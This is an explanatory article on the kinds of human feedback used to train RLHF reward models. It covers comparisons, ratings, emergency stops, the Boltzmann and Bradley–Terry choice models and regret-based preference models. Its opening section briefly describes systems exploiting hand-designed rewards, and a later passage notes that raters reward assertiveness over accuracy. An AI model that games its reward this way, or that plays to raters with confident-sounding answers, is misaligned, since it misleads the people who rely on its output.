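# Types of human feedback for training reward models: critiques, comparisons, emergency stops, importance labels, natural language and similarity queries

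## What human feedback is for, and the types there are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains computer systems on people's reactions to what those systems do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula called a reward function assigns a number to each thing a system does, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. RLHF starts without a reward function, so people respond to samples of behaviour, a separate model (the reward model) learns from their responses to predict how good people would find any given behaviour, and the system trains on those predictions. Many of the basic techniques come from robotics and control, but the method became widely known through large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

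The most familiar form of human feedback is a choice between two chatbot answers. Most large language model pipelines still rely mainly on such choices, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). But people can also call a single behaviour good or bad, stop a robot partway through a task, mark the part of an image that mattered, write a comment, or say which of two behaviours is more like a third. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) call each of these kinds of interaction a feedback type in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

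### Why the reward is learned

Writing a reward function by hand takes a lot of work and a good knowledge of the task. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting feedback, note that systems also readily find unexpected ways to score highly on a hand-designed reward. For example, rewarding a household robot for each tile it mops gives it no reason to keep a dripping mop off the carpet. The designer can add a penalty for wet carpets, and another for each new problem, but the owners also have wishes about where the cups go and which cleaner suits a wooden table. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself.

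A chatbot's designer has little to start from, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but people can recognise one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method for language models, Lambert says a core intuition for why feedback data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it is usually impractical for people to reward each action themselves, because it takes too much effort, training has to wait for each reward, and people find it hard to score single actions consistently. In RLHF, people therefore give feedback at their own pace on a small sample of behaviour, and the reward model estimates the rewards for the rest.

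### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation a system faces at one moment, and an *action* is what it does in that state. Metz and colleagues use the household robot as a running example. Its state is the room as its cameras and sensors register it, and an action can be as small as a command to one motor or as large as picking up a cup. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a continuous stretch of a trajectory, and an *episode* is a complete run of a task.

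Each step earns a reward r(s, a), which depends on the state s and the action a. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less unless γ = 1. The system's *policy* is the rule or network it uses to choose an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

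Suppose the robot's owner values each clean tile at +1 and a wet carpet at −5. With γ = 1, a route straight across the carpet that cleans four tiles has a return of 4 − 5 = −1. A detour that leaves time for only three tiles has a return of 3, so the detour is better. These invented values represent the *true reward*, the reward function that the owner's feedback is supposed to reflect. The robot can't access the true reward, so it uses a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour in its place. Metz and colleagues add that a true reward may not exist where the standard is subjective, as with aesthetic judgments, and people's preferences are inconsistent.

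These terms also apply to chatbots, with some adjustment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the prompt as the initial state and the model's whole answer as the action. There is no next state, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next in training. A trajectory is then one prompt with one response, and its return is a single score. Language models that work as agents, using software tools over many steps, are closer to the robot example because feedback can cover a whole run of tool calls or a single call.

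### Once round the loop

The robot acts using its current policy, which may be random at the start, and stores the trajectories. A program then selects which clips to show a person. On the platform that Yuan and colleagues built, the selection can be random, or it can favour recent behaviour or pairs of segments on which the current reward model's predictions disagree most. A person watches one clip of the robot mopping across the carpet and another of it mopping round the carpet, and picks the second. The platform stores each pair with a label of (1, 0) if the person preferred the first clip, (0, 1) if they preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

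Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's answers as probable as possible under an assumed rule for how people answer. After enough pairs in which the dry-carpet clip won, the model scores crossing the carpet low, although no one mentioned carpets. It may equally have learned something else those clips had in common. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using the reward model's estimates in place of the usual rewards. No person needs to be present for this, so the policy can practise on far more behaviour than anyone has watched.

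The new policy behaves differently from the old one, so the loop starts again. Feedback on a clumsy early robot provides little information about the choices a better robot faces. Chatbot developers have the same problem, so they prefer to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected such data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Each round is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, and his example of a small contract costs about $500,000. Other AI models now provide some of the data instead of people, but the proportion is unknown for the latest systems.

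### Six attributes of an answer

Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback types by six attributes, adapted from earlier work by Metz and others. One of them, *arity*, is the number of behaviours that a piece of feedback covers. "That was good" covers one behaviour, "the second was better" covers two, and a ranking of five chatbot answers covers five. Someone who judges behaviours one at a time has nothing to compare them with and must keep their standard consistent. A long ranking conveys more than a comparison of two but takes more mental effort.

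Types of feedback also differ in *involvement*, or how much they require of the person. Watching requires the least, since a person can judge a landing without being able to fly. Producing the behaviour oneself requires the most, but each answer usually provides more information. Shared control falls between the two, as when someone pushes a robot's arm onto a better path while it is moving.

*Granularity* is the length of behaviour being judged. An owner might rate a whole afternoon's cleaning, the folding of one shirt, or the placing of one cup. Longer stretches give the person more context, but the learner has to work out which of the many steps earned the rating (the credit assignment problem). Judging each step makes this much easier but is tedious. *Abstraction* separates judgments of raw behaviour ("I prefer this clip") from judgments of features ("distance from the carpet matters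 more than speed"). A learner can often use feature-level answers more easily, if someone has found features worth asking about, but people may find raw clips easier to judge.

The last two attributes concern the person's state of mind. *Explicitness* is whether the person is communicating on purpose. A click on a thumbs-down button is explicit feedback, and a grimace is implicit. Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret. *Intent* is what the person is trying to do. Evaluative feedback grades a behaviour, instructive feedback shows what to do, and descriptive feedback supplies information about the task ("wooden surfaces need the special cleaner"). Feedback has literal intent when the person is not trying to teach, as when an owner grabs the mop to keep the carpet dry and anything the robot learns is a by-product.

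That distinction ought to matter, because people who mean to teach may act differently from people who are just doing a task. However, Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Milli and Dragan, who found that a learner can infer the reward better by assuming literal intent, meaning that the person is just doing the task, even when the person is trying to teach.

### Which types can train a reward model alone

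The survey divides eleven classes of feedback into three groups. Seven are primary, meaning that any one of them is enough to fit a reward model. These include critiques, comparisons and natural language.

Emergency stops (e-stops) and importance labels supplement other types of feedback. E-stops are rare, and they show that something was wrong but not what would have been right. An importance label marks what mattered to a judgment, so it needs a judgment to go with it.

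Feature traces and similarity queries form the representation group. They help a system pick out the relevant aspects of behaviour before it learns which of them people like. For example, if a person guides a robot arm steadily closer to a fragile vase, the robot can learn "closeness to the vase" as a feature. It must learn from another type of feedback whether closeness is good or bad.

| Type | Group | What the person does | Behaviours per answer | Intent |
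|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Primary | Judges one behaviour, often just good or bad | One | Evaluative |
| Comparison | Primary | States which behaviour is better | Two or more | Evaluative |
| Natural language | Primary | Comments on a behaviour in words (a written critique) | One | Descriptive |
| E-stop | Supplementary | Halts a behaviour partway | One | Literal |
| Importance label | Supplementary | Marks the part or feature that mattered | Varies | Descriptive |
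| Feature trace | Representation | Gives a trajectory along which one feature steadily rises or falls | One | Descriptive |
| Similarity query | Representation | Says which of two behaviours is more like a third | Three | Descriptive |

Another common type is the *demonstration*, in which a person shows the desired behaviour from start to finish. Kaufmann and colleagues leave demonstrations out of their eleven classes because people usually record them beforehand, as a starting point for the reward model, rather than in response to the system's behaviour. Demonstrations can also provide comparisons. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), a demonstration from a teacher who makes no errors implies that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every alternative.

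A *correction* is a person's improved version of a behaviour the system has finished. An *intervention* improves the behaviour while it is still going on. A correction leaves the learner with both versions, whereas after an intervention the learner can only estimate how the original would have continued.

In *reward sketching*, a person watches a recording of a single trajectory and draws a curve with the mouse, higher where things are going well, which gives the learner a number for every moment. In a simpler variant, people mark the points where the system moves towards its goal or away from it, but they tend to mark short-term actions that are easy to judge and neglect progress over a longer stretch.

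*Proxy rewards* are rough reward functions that a person supplies or picks from a list of simple candidates, then refines after seeing the resulting behaviour. *Social feedback* consists of facial reactions and gestures. To interpret these, one group of researchers first gave people incentives to want a known outcome, learned which reactions went with which rewards, and then used that mapping to train a policy. The drawback is that a person has to watch throughout training.

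### Other ways to divide the field

Metz and colleagues reviewed 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and identified nine dimensions of human feedback. They write for interface designers as much as for machine learning researchers, so they group the dimensions by whether they concern the person, the interface or the reward model. The dimensions for the person are intent, form of expression and engagement. Those for the interface are whether feedback is absolute or relative, whether it is about instances, features or the wider context, and whether its target is observed or hypothetical. Those for the reward model are the length of behaviour the feedback covers, the number of possible answers and whether there are other sources of feedback. The review also pairs the dimensions with seven quality criteria, including ease, precision and informativeness.

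Engagement is the most useful of the dimensions that have no counterpart among the six attributes. It describes whether a person gives feedback because the system asked or unprompted. Chatbot users can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a click probably signals an unusually strong reaction, and silence might mean agreement. A learner that treats optional clicks like answers to a questionnaire will misinterpret both the clicks and the silence.

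The two schemes sometimes use the same term for different things. Kaufmann and colleagues count natural language as explicit, since the person means to give feedback. Metz and colleagues also define explicit feedback as deliberate, but their formal definition depends on whether the raw input needs a further model to turn it into a reward value. They list natural language as implicit because a sentence needs such a model, unlike a slider position. Corrections are also classified differently, as feedback on a single behaviour in the survey and as relative feedback in the nine-dimension framework.

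Papers also differ in how they divide feedback into types. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, group interactions by what a person receives and returns into four families, which are showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. In their lunar-lander task, people flew the craft, gave a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two flights, or used a slider to select the best portion of one. In this scheme, an off switch is a special case of critique, because it divides a trajectory into an acceptable first part and an unacceptable remainder. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), by contrast, treats emergency stops as a separate type, alongside demonstrations and comparisons. The 2026 survey of language-model feedback divides feedback into ordinal, cardinal and linguistic forms, and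 counts demonstrations as linguistic.

Kaufmann and colleagues have changed their own classification. The first version of their survey, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), has a flat list of ten classes, with no entry for natural language and a class of "task descriptions" where proxy rewards later appear. A later preprint still contains a drafting note with a proposal to merge the supplementary and representation groups. They also treat e-stops inconsistently, introducing them as an "active" type of feedback in the text but listing the person as a passive observer in the table.

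These classifications are conventions, and most disagreements about them are harmless, but classifying e-stops as implicit and literal affects what a learner infers from them. If the owner stops the robot only to save the carpet, the timing of the stop is evidence of when the danger outweighed the value of letting the robot finish. But an owner who wants to teach the robot a lesson might stop it much earlier, at the first step towards the carpet, and a learner that assumed literal intent would conclude that the harm began there.

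## One model for all types: feedback as a noisy choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed interpreting many kinds of feedback as choices. In their model, a person picks one option from a set and tends to pick options with a higher reward, so the learner can infer the reward from the pick. For example, an owner who stops the robot at the edge of the carpet could have let it carry on, so the learner can conclude that the owner expected carrying on to be worse.

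### Options, grounding and noise

The *choice set* C contains everything the learner assumes the person could have chosen. It is explicit when the person picks the better of two clips, but implicit when they demonstrate a task, because nobody lists the other ways of doing it.

A reward function scores trajectories, but many options, such as the instruction "avoid the carpet", are not trajectories. The *grounding* ψ therefore maps each option to a trajectory, or to several trajectories with a probability for each. "Avoid the carpet" might map to every route that stays off the carpet, all equally likely.

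The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. R(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that c maps to, or the average return if there are several. The *rationality coefficient* β is a number for how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best. This formula is the Boltzmann distribution, so papers often describe such a person as "Boltzmann-rational".

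Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose someone's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the one that adds no further assumptions (has maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower β for a larger ε. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another way to derive the formula, in which the person perceives each option's value with a random error drawn from a bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and picks whichever option seems best.

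A less attractive consequence of the formula is that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, considers 11 equally good chatbot answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, although there are only two distinct answers. Pitis also proves that this independence, together with a few other conditions, requires the exponential form when there are three or more options. These conditions don't require it when there are only two, so the exponential form is a convenient convention for ordinary comparisons.

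### Two options: the Bradley–Terry model

If the choice set contains just two trajectories, the formula becomes

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(β R(τ₁)) / (exp(β R(τ₁)) + exp(β R(τ₂)))

where τ₁ ≻ τ₂ means that the person prefers the first. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β R(τ₁)) gives

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))) = σ(β (R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

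The robot's detour round the carpet cleaned three tiles and had a return of 3. Suppose a slower detour cleans two tiles and has a return of 2. The owner picks the better detour with probability 0.525 when β = 0.1, which is barely better than chance, 0.731 when β = 1, and 0.99995 when β = 10, or about one mistake in 22,000 answers.

Choices don't determine β and the scale of the rewards separately because, as Pitis notes, doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1, and the reward model learns the scale. Adding the same constant to both returns also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a chatbot answer's score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other answers' scores.

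To fit a reward network r̂, a program minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | r̂) + μ₂ log P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁ | r̂)]

over all the labelled pairs, where (μ₁, μ₂) is the pair's label, such as (1, 0) when the person preferred τ₁. If the network gives a probability of 0.731 to the option the person chose, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose the other option, it adds 1.31. A network that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the push is strongest where the network was most confidently wrong.

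### From an answer to a belief about the reward

Minimising the loss produces a single reward function. A learner can instead keep a probability for every candidate reward function and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the owner values a wet carpet at −5, or the owner doesn't mind wet carpets. The owner then says they prefer the three-tile detour to the four-tile route across the carpet. If the owner minds, the detour returns 3 and the carpet route −1, so with β = 1 this answer has a probability of 0.98. If the owner doesn't mind, the returns are 3 and 4, and the probability is 0.27. The robot's belief that the owner minds rises from 50% to 79%. With β = 0.1 it would rise only to 56%, and with β = 10 to more than 99.99%. A learner that overestimates β will be too confident in what it infers from each answer.

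In the limit of infinite β, the person never errs, and each answer becomes a set of inequalities:

R(ψ(c)) ≥ R(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

These are easiest to picture when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features. Let w₁ be the value of a clean tile and w₂ the value of a carpet crossing. Each possible reward function is then a point on a plane. Preferring the detour (three tiles, no crossing) to the direct route (four tiles, one crossing) means that 3w₁ ≥ 4w₁ + w₂, or w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the answer rules out the half of the plane on one side of it. With more features the line becomes a flat surface, but one comparison still rules out half of the space.

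The true weights (1, −5) are consistent with this answer, but so are the weights (−1, −5) of an owner who dislikes clean tiles. If the owner also prefers cleaning three tiles to cleaning two, w₁ can't be negative, and the two answers leave a wedge covering an eighth of the plane. The wedge still contains both (1, −2) and (1, −100). To tell a mild dislike of wet carpets from a severe one, the robot has to ask a harder question, such as whether ten extra tiles would justify a crossing.

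With a finite β, an answer makes the rewards that conflict with it less probable but doesn't eliminate them. This is usually safer, because with an infinite β one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues cite theoretical work by Skalse and Abate on learning from demonstrations, which found that a learner that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error in that assumption. Boltzmann learners tolerate quite a range of errors.

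### The same formula for other types

A designer applies the model to another type of feedback by specifying the choice set and the grounding. Jeon and colleagues do this for ten types, and the main ones are below.

| Type | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
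| Correction | The improved version and the robot's original | Itself |
| Push during a movement (an intervention) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | Stop: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the full planned path |
| Good/bad judgment | "Good" or "bad" | "Good": the robot's trajectory. "Bad": the trajectory the person expected |
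| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally likely |

Jeon and colleagues call the push a correction and the finished version an improvement.

The size of the choice set largely determines how much the learner infers. In the table, a correction shows only that the new version beats the old one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) instead lets the person choose among all possible changes to the trajectory, so a correction implies that no other change would have been better. This is far more informative if it is true, but it is a strong assumption about someone who only meant to fix one mistake. A demonstration likewise implies that no other trajectory would have been better. In Jeon and colleagues' example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, comparing two paths that both reach the goal provides no information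 about the goal's value. A demonstration does, because the person could also have shown a path that never reached the goal.

Some groundings are hard to use in practice. Studies have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so a "bad" maps to the trajectory the person expected, which the robot may never see. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that demonstrations need a very large, possibly infinite, choice set, which makes the sum in the formula impractical to calculate. A common solution, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* also uses, is to treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time. Each action's probability depends on the best return still available after it.

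Jeon and colleagues say the model applies to many types of feedback, but not all. They had to modify the original methods for some types to make them fit. Numerical ratings fit awkwardly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* maps every rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory, which on its own would make a 2 and a 9 equally probable, so the learner needs another rule connecting numbers to returns. Similarity queries fit even less naturally, since two behaviours can be alike without either being good.

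### Combining answers of different types

If answers are independent once the reward is known, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, Cₙ)

Each answer can have its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the owner who preferred the detour later stops the robot at the edge of the carpet, after it has cleaned one tile. Stopping has a return of 1. Carrying on has a return of −1 if the penalty for wet carpets is 5, and 4 if there is no penalty. With β = 1, the probability of the stop is 0.88 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Multiplying these by the probabilities for the comparison raises the robot's estimated probability that the owner minds wet carpets from 79% to 98.5%.

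Jeon and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A hand-written reward that worked in two training environments was consistent with many possible rewards, and some of these produced bad movements elsewhere. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining reward produced the right movement in all four environments.

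*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural-network method based on the same product of likelihoods. The method combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops without hand-set weights for each type. It uses a different formula for stops, in which a stop becomes more likely as mistakes accumulate. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, the combination scored between 93.5 and 100 in six simulated tasks. It did better than averaging separately trained reward models. But in a lunar-lander task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, compared with 93.5 for all four types together. Part of the gain from combining types came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the small grid worlds.

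They also tested what happens when the learner misjudges how noisy one type of feedback is. In two grid worlds, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its performance when the misjudged type was comparisons, ratings or stops, while learners using only the misjudged type fell to as little as 10%. Misjudging demonstrations cut the combined learner's performance to between 38% and 50%. All of this feedback was synthetic, and real people may break the independence assumption. An owner who wrongly believes the mop is dry will make the same mistake in a comparison and in deciding whether to stop the robot, and multiplying the probabilities counts that mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

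### When the learner assumes the wrong options

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To measure the effect, they simulated people choosing the best demonstration from one set of routes through grid worlds with lava, while the robot assumed a different set. They measured regret as the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set, whereas the usual comparison is with acting on the true reward. Median regret was zero for all five classes of error, so the wrong set often made no difference to behaviour, but in the worst class the mean was 2.06 and the maximum 24.7.

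This class combined two errors, because the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best route and also left out options the person did have. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter or had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, when the person wanted to avoid both.

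Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, which makes this worst case less likely. But assuming too many options can also cause mistakes, as it did for the peanut robot. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the learner knows which two behaviours the person saw.

### When errors are not random

Under the Boltzmann formula, mistakes are common when two options are nearly equal and almost never happen when one is much better. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is large. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a simple fix from Christiano and others, which assumes that 10% of answers are random, so the probability of choosing the better option never exceeds 95%.

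Bias is harder to fix because it pushes many judgements in the same direction. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people judging chatbot answers tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to check. Collecting more of these judgements only gives the learner more evidence that assertiveness should be rewarded. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods use one fixed β for all the data, and proposes varying it so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly before choosing noisily among them, which isn't how people with limited knowledge behave.

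Some patterns of preference don't fit any reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. The same survey reports that if annotators want different things, revealing the mix of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers rather than comparisons of two.

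A program will still fit a reward to such data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimizing the loss then gives the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The choice of pairs can therefore change the reward. Suppose each preference in the cycle holds two-thirds of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If A is never compared with C, the model predicts that people will choose A over C 80% of the time, but they actually do so a third of the time.

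### When people judge by something other than summed reward

Even a person who makes no mistakes may not choose the option with the highest summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compare two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the second includes any damage, but most people would probably prefer the second.

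Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best decisions available:

regret(τ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V*(sₜ) is the best expected return from the current state, and Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the best expected return after taking the action in the clip. An optimal action adds nothing to the clip's total regret. This regret is a property of the clip that someone is judging, not of a learned reward. The probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)).

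They tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The team had first taught the participants the rewards as amounts of money, including +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, though neither model was close to perfect. Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, but both models led to it when the sets were large.

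The summed-reward model has another weakness in tasks that can end early. If a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry. Adding 2 to every reward makes it gain 1 point per step instead, so it should avoid the goal for ever. The summed-reward model can't distinguish these two reward functions from comparisons of equally long clips, because the constant cancels out. A regret model can, because the best decisions are different. But it takes more computation, since the learner must estimate optimal behaviour for each reward function it considers, and it assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour.

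*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then recovers a score for how far each action falls short of the best one. If that score were exact, using it as a reward would still favour the best actions, since they score 0 and all others score less.

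The way people judge can also be influenced. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it. People's answers moved towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked, but only the summed-reward training carried over to a new task, possibly because the regret training had tired people. The summed-reward training brought answers closer to the matching preference model, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

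For chatbots, the two models are mostly equivalent because training usually treats each answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language models that make decisions over many steps.

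## Judging one behaviour and comparing two

To give a critique, a person watches one clip or reads one answer, then rates it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a number of stars or a slider. Most developers collect comparisons instead, even though a rating seems to offer more, since it gives an amount as well as an order. The usual explanation is that people are bad at using scales and good at choosing, but studies with real people only partly support this.

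### Turning a critique into a training target

Ratings are easy to train on because the reward model can try to predict the rating itself. If y is the person's rating of trajectory τ and R̂(τ) is the model's score for it, training minimises the average squared error over the N rated trajectories:

L = (1/N) Σ (y − R̂(τ))²

This is ordinary regression. *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Makarov, 2024) uses it for simulated control tasks. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses a version for chatbot answers rated from 1 to 7. It rescales the ratings to 0–1 and applies the logistic function σ to the model's score to keep it in the same range. If a 1 becomes 0 and a 7 becomes 1, a rating of 4 becomes 0.5, and a model that predicts 0.8 for that answer adds 0.09 to the sum.

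Good/bad labels make training a reward model a classification problem. σ(R̂(τ)) is the model's estimate of the probability that the person will say "good", so the loss is −log σ(R̂(τ)) for a "good" and −log(1 − σ(R̂(τ))) for a "bad". Unlike comparisons, these labels give the scores a zero point, so a positive score means that people would probably approve. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained as classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two chatbot datasets, although the labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

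A label can cover a whole episode or a single action. Labelling a whole episode is quick and reflects the result the owner cares about, but it doesn't show which actions led to that result, which is the credit assignment problem. Labelling single actions locates the mistake, but the person has to foresee where each action leads. Labelling clips is a compromise. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated simulated robots in clips of up to 200 time steps, because 50 steps were too few to assess the behaviour and much longer clips make learning harder.

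For chatbots, the equivalent choice is between labelling the final answer and labelling each step of the reasoning. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* cites two studies in which step labels helped models generalise.

People who label actions live also react late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Human feedback typically lags by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a "good" could arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the one it was meant for. Their program assumes a fixed delay and also gives earlier decisions some credit, which shrinks the further back they are. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), where people labelled actions −1, 0 or 1, an assumed delay of one step (just over a second) worked well.

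### People use scales differently

Someone who rates an answer on its own has to remember what a 3 means, and people disagree about that. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. A reward model fitted to such ratings partly learns how individual raters use the scale.

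Many raters also leave most of the scale unused. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), over 85% of the ratings on a five-point scale were 1s or 5s. Bansal and colleagues found that about 80% of chatbot answers received more than 4 out of 7, and people often gave a 7. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues warn in *Bridging the Gap* that a single score may not separate answers of similar quality, which developers need to do once most answers are decent.

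One person's standards can also shift. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list fatigue, growing experience with the task and "straightlining", which means giving the same response every time, whatever is on the screen. They knew of no study that had measured how fatigue affects reward learning.

Better instructions help raters agree. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked professional translators to score machine translations from 0% to 100%. They then added a tutorial, steps of 5% and a description of each range, such as "needs light proofreading" for 65–80%. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.

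### Punishment as "worse than I expected"

People also grade a learner against its own past behaviour, and written descriptions help less with this problem. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two episodes the dog behaved as described. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

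In the third episode every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave on its first step, using a slider that ran from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise and treats. The average was 9.8 among people who had been watching a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had been watching an alright dog, and −10.8 among those who had been watching a good dog. People praised or punished the same action in the same place depending on what the dog had done before.

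MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback approximates the *advantage* of an action:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V^π(s) is the expected return if the system follows its current policy π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then follows π. The difference, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than following the current policy. The regret model of human preference uses a similar subtraction, but compares the action with the best policy instead of the current one.

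Suppose the household robot chooses its whole route in one decision. The slow detour round the carpet has a return of 2. If the robot has been driving across the carpet, for a return of −1, the slow detour has an advantage of 3 and, in this reading, deserves praise. Once the robot has learned the faster detour, with a return of 3, the slow one has an advantage of −1 and deserves a scolding, because it is worse than the person expected.

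The noisy-choice model grounds a "bad" in the same way, which makes a critique a comparison with one side invisible:

P("bad") = σ(β (R(τ_expected) − R(τ_shown)))

With β = 1, the owner calls the slow detour bad 5% of the time when expecting a wet carpet and 73% of the time when expecting the fast detour. If a learner pools early and late labels as if they shared one standard, the labels will appear to contradict each other.

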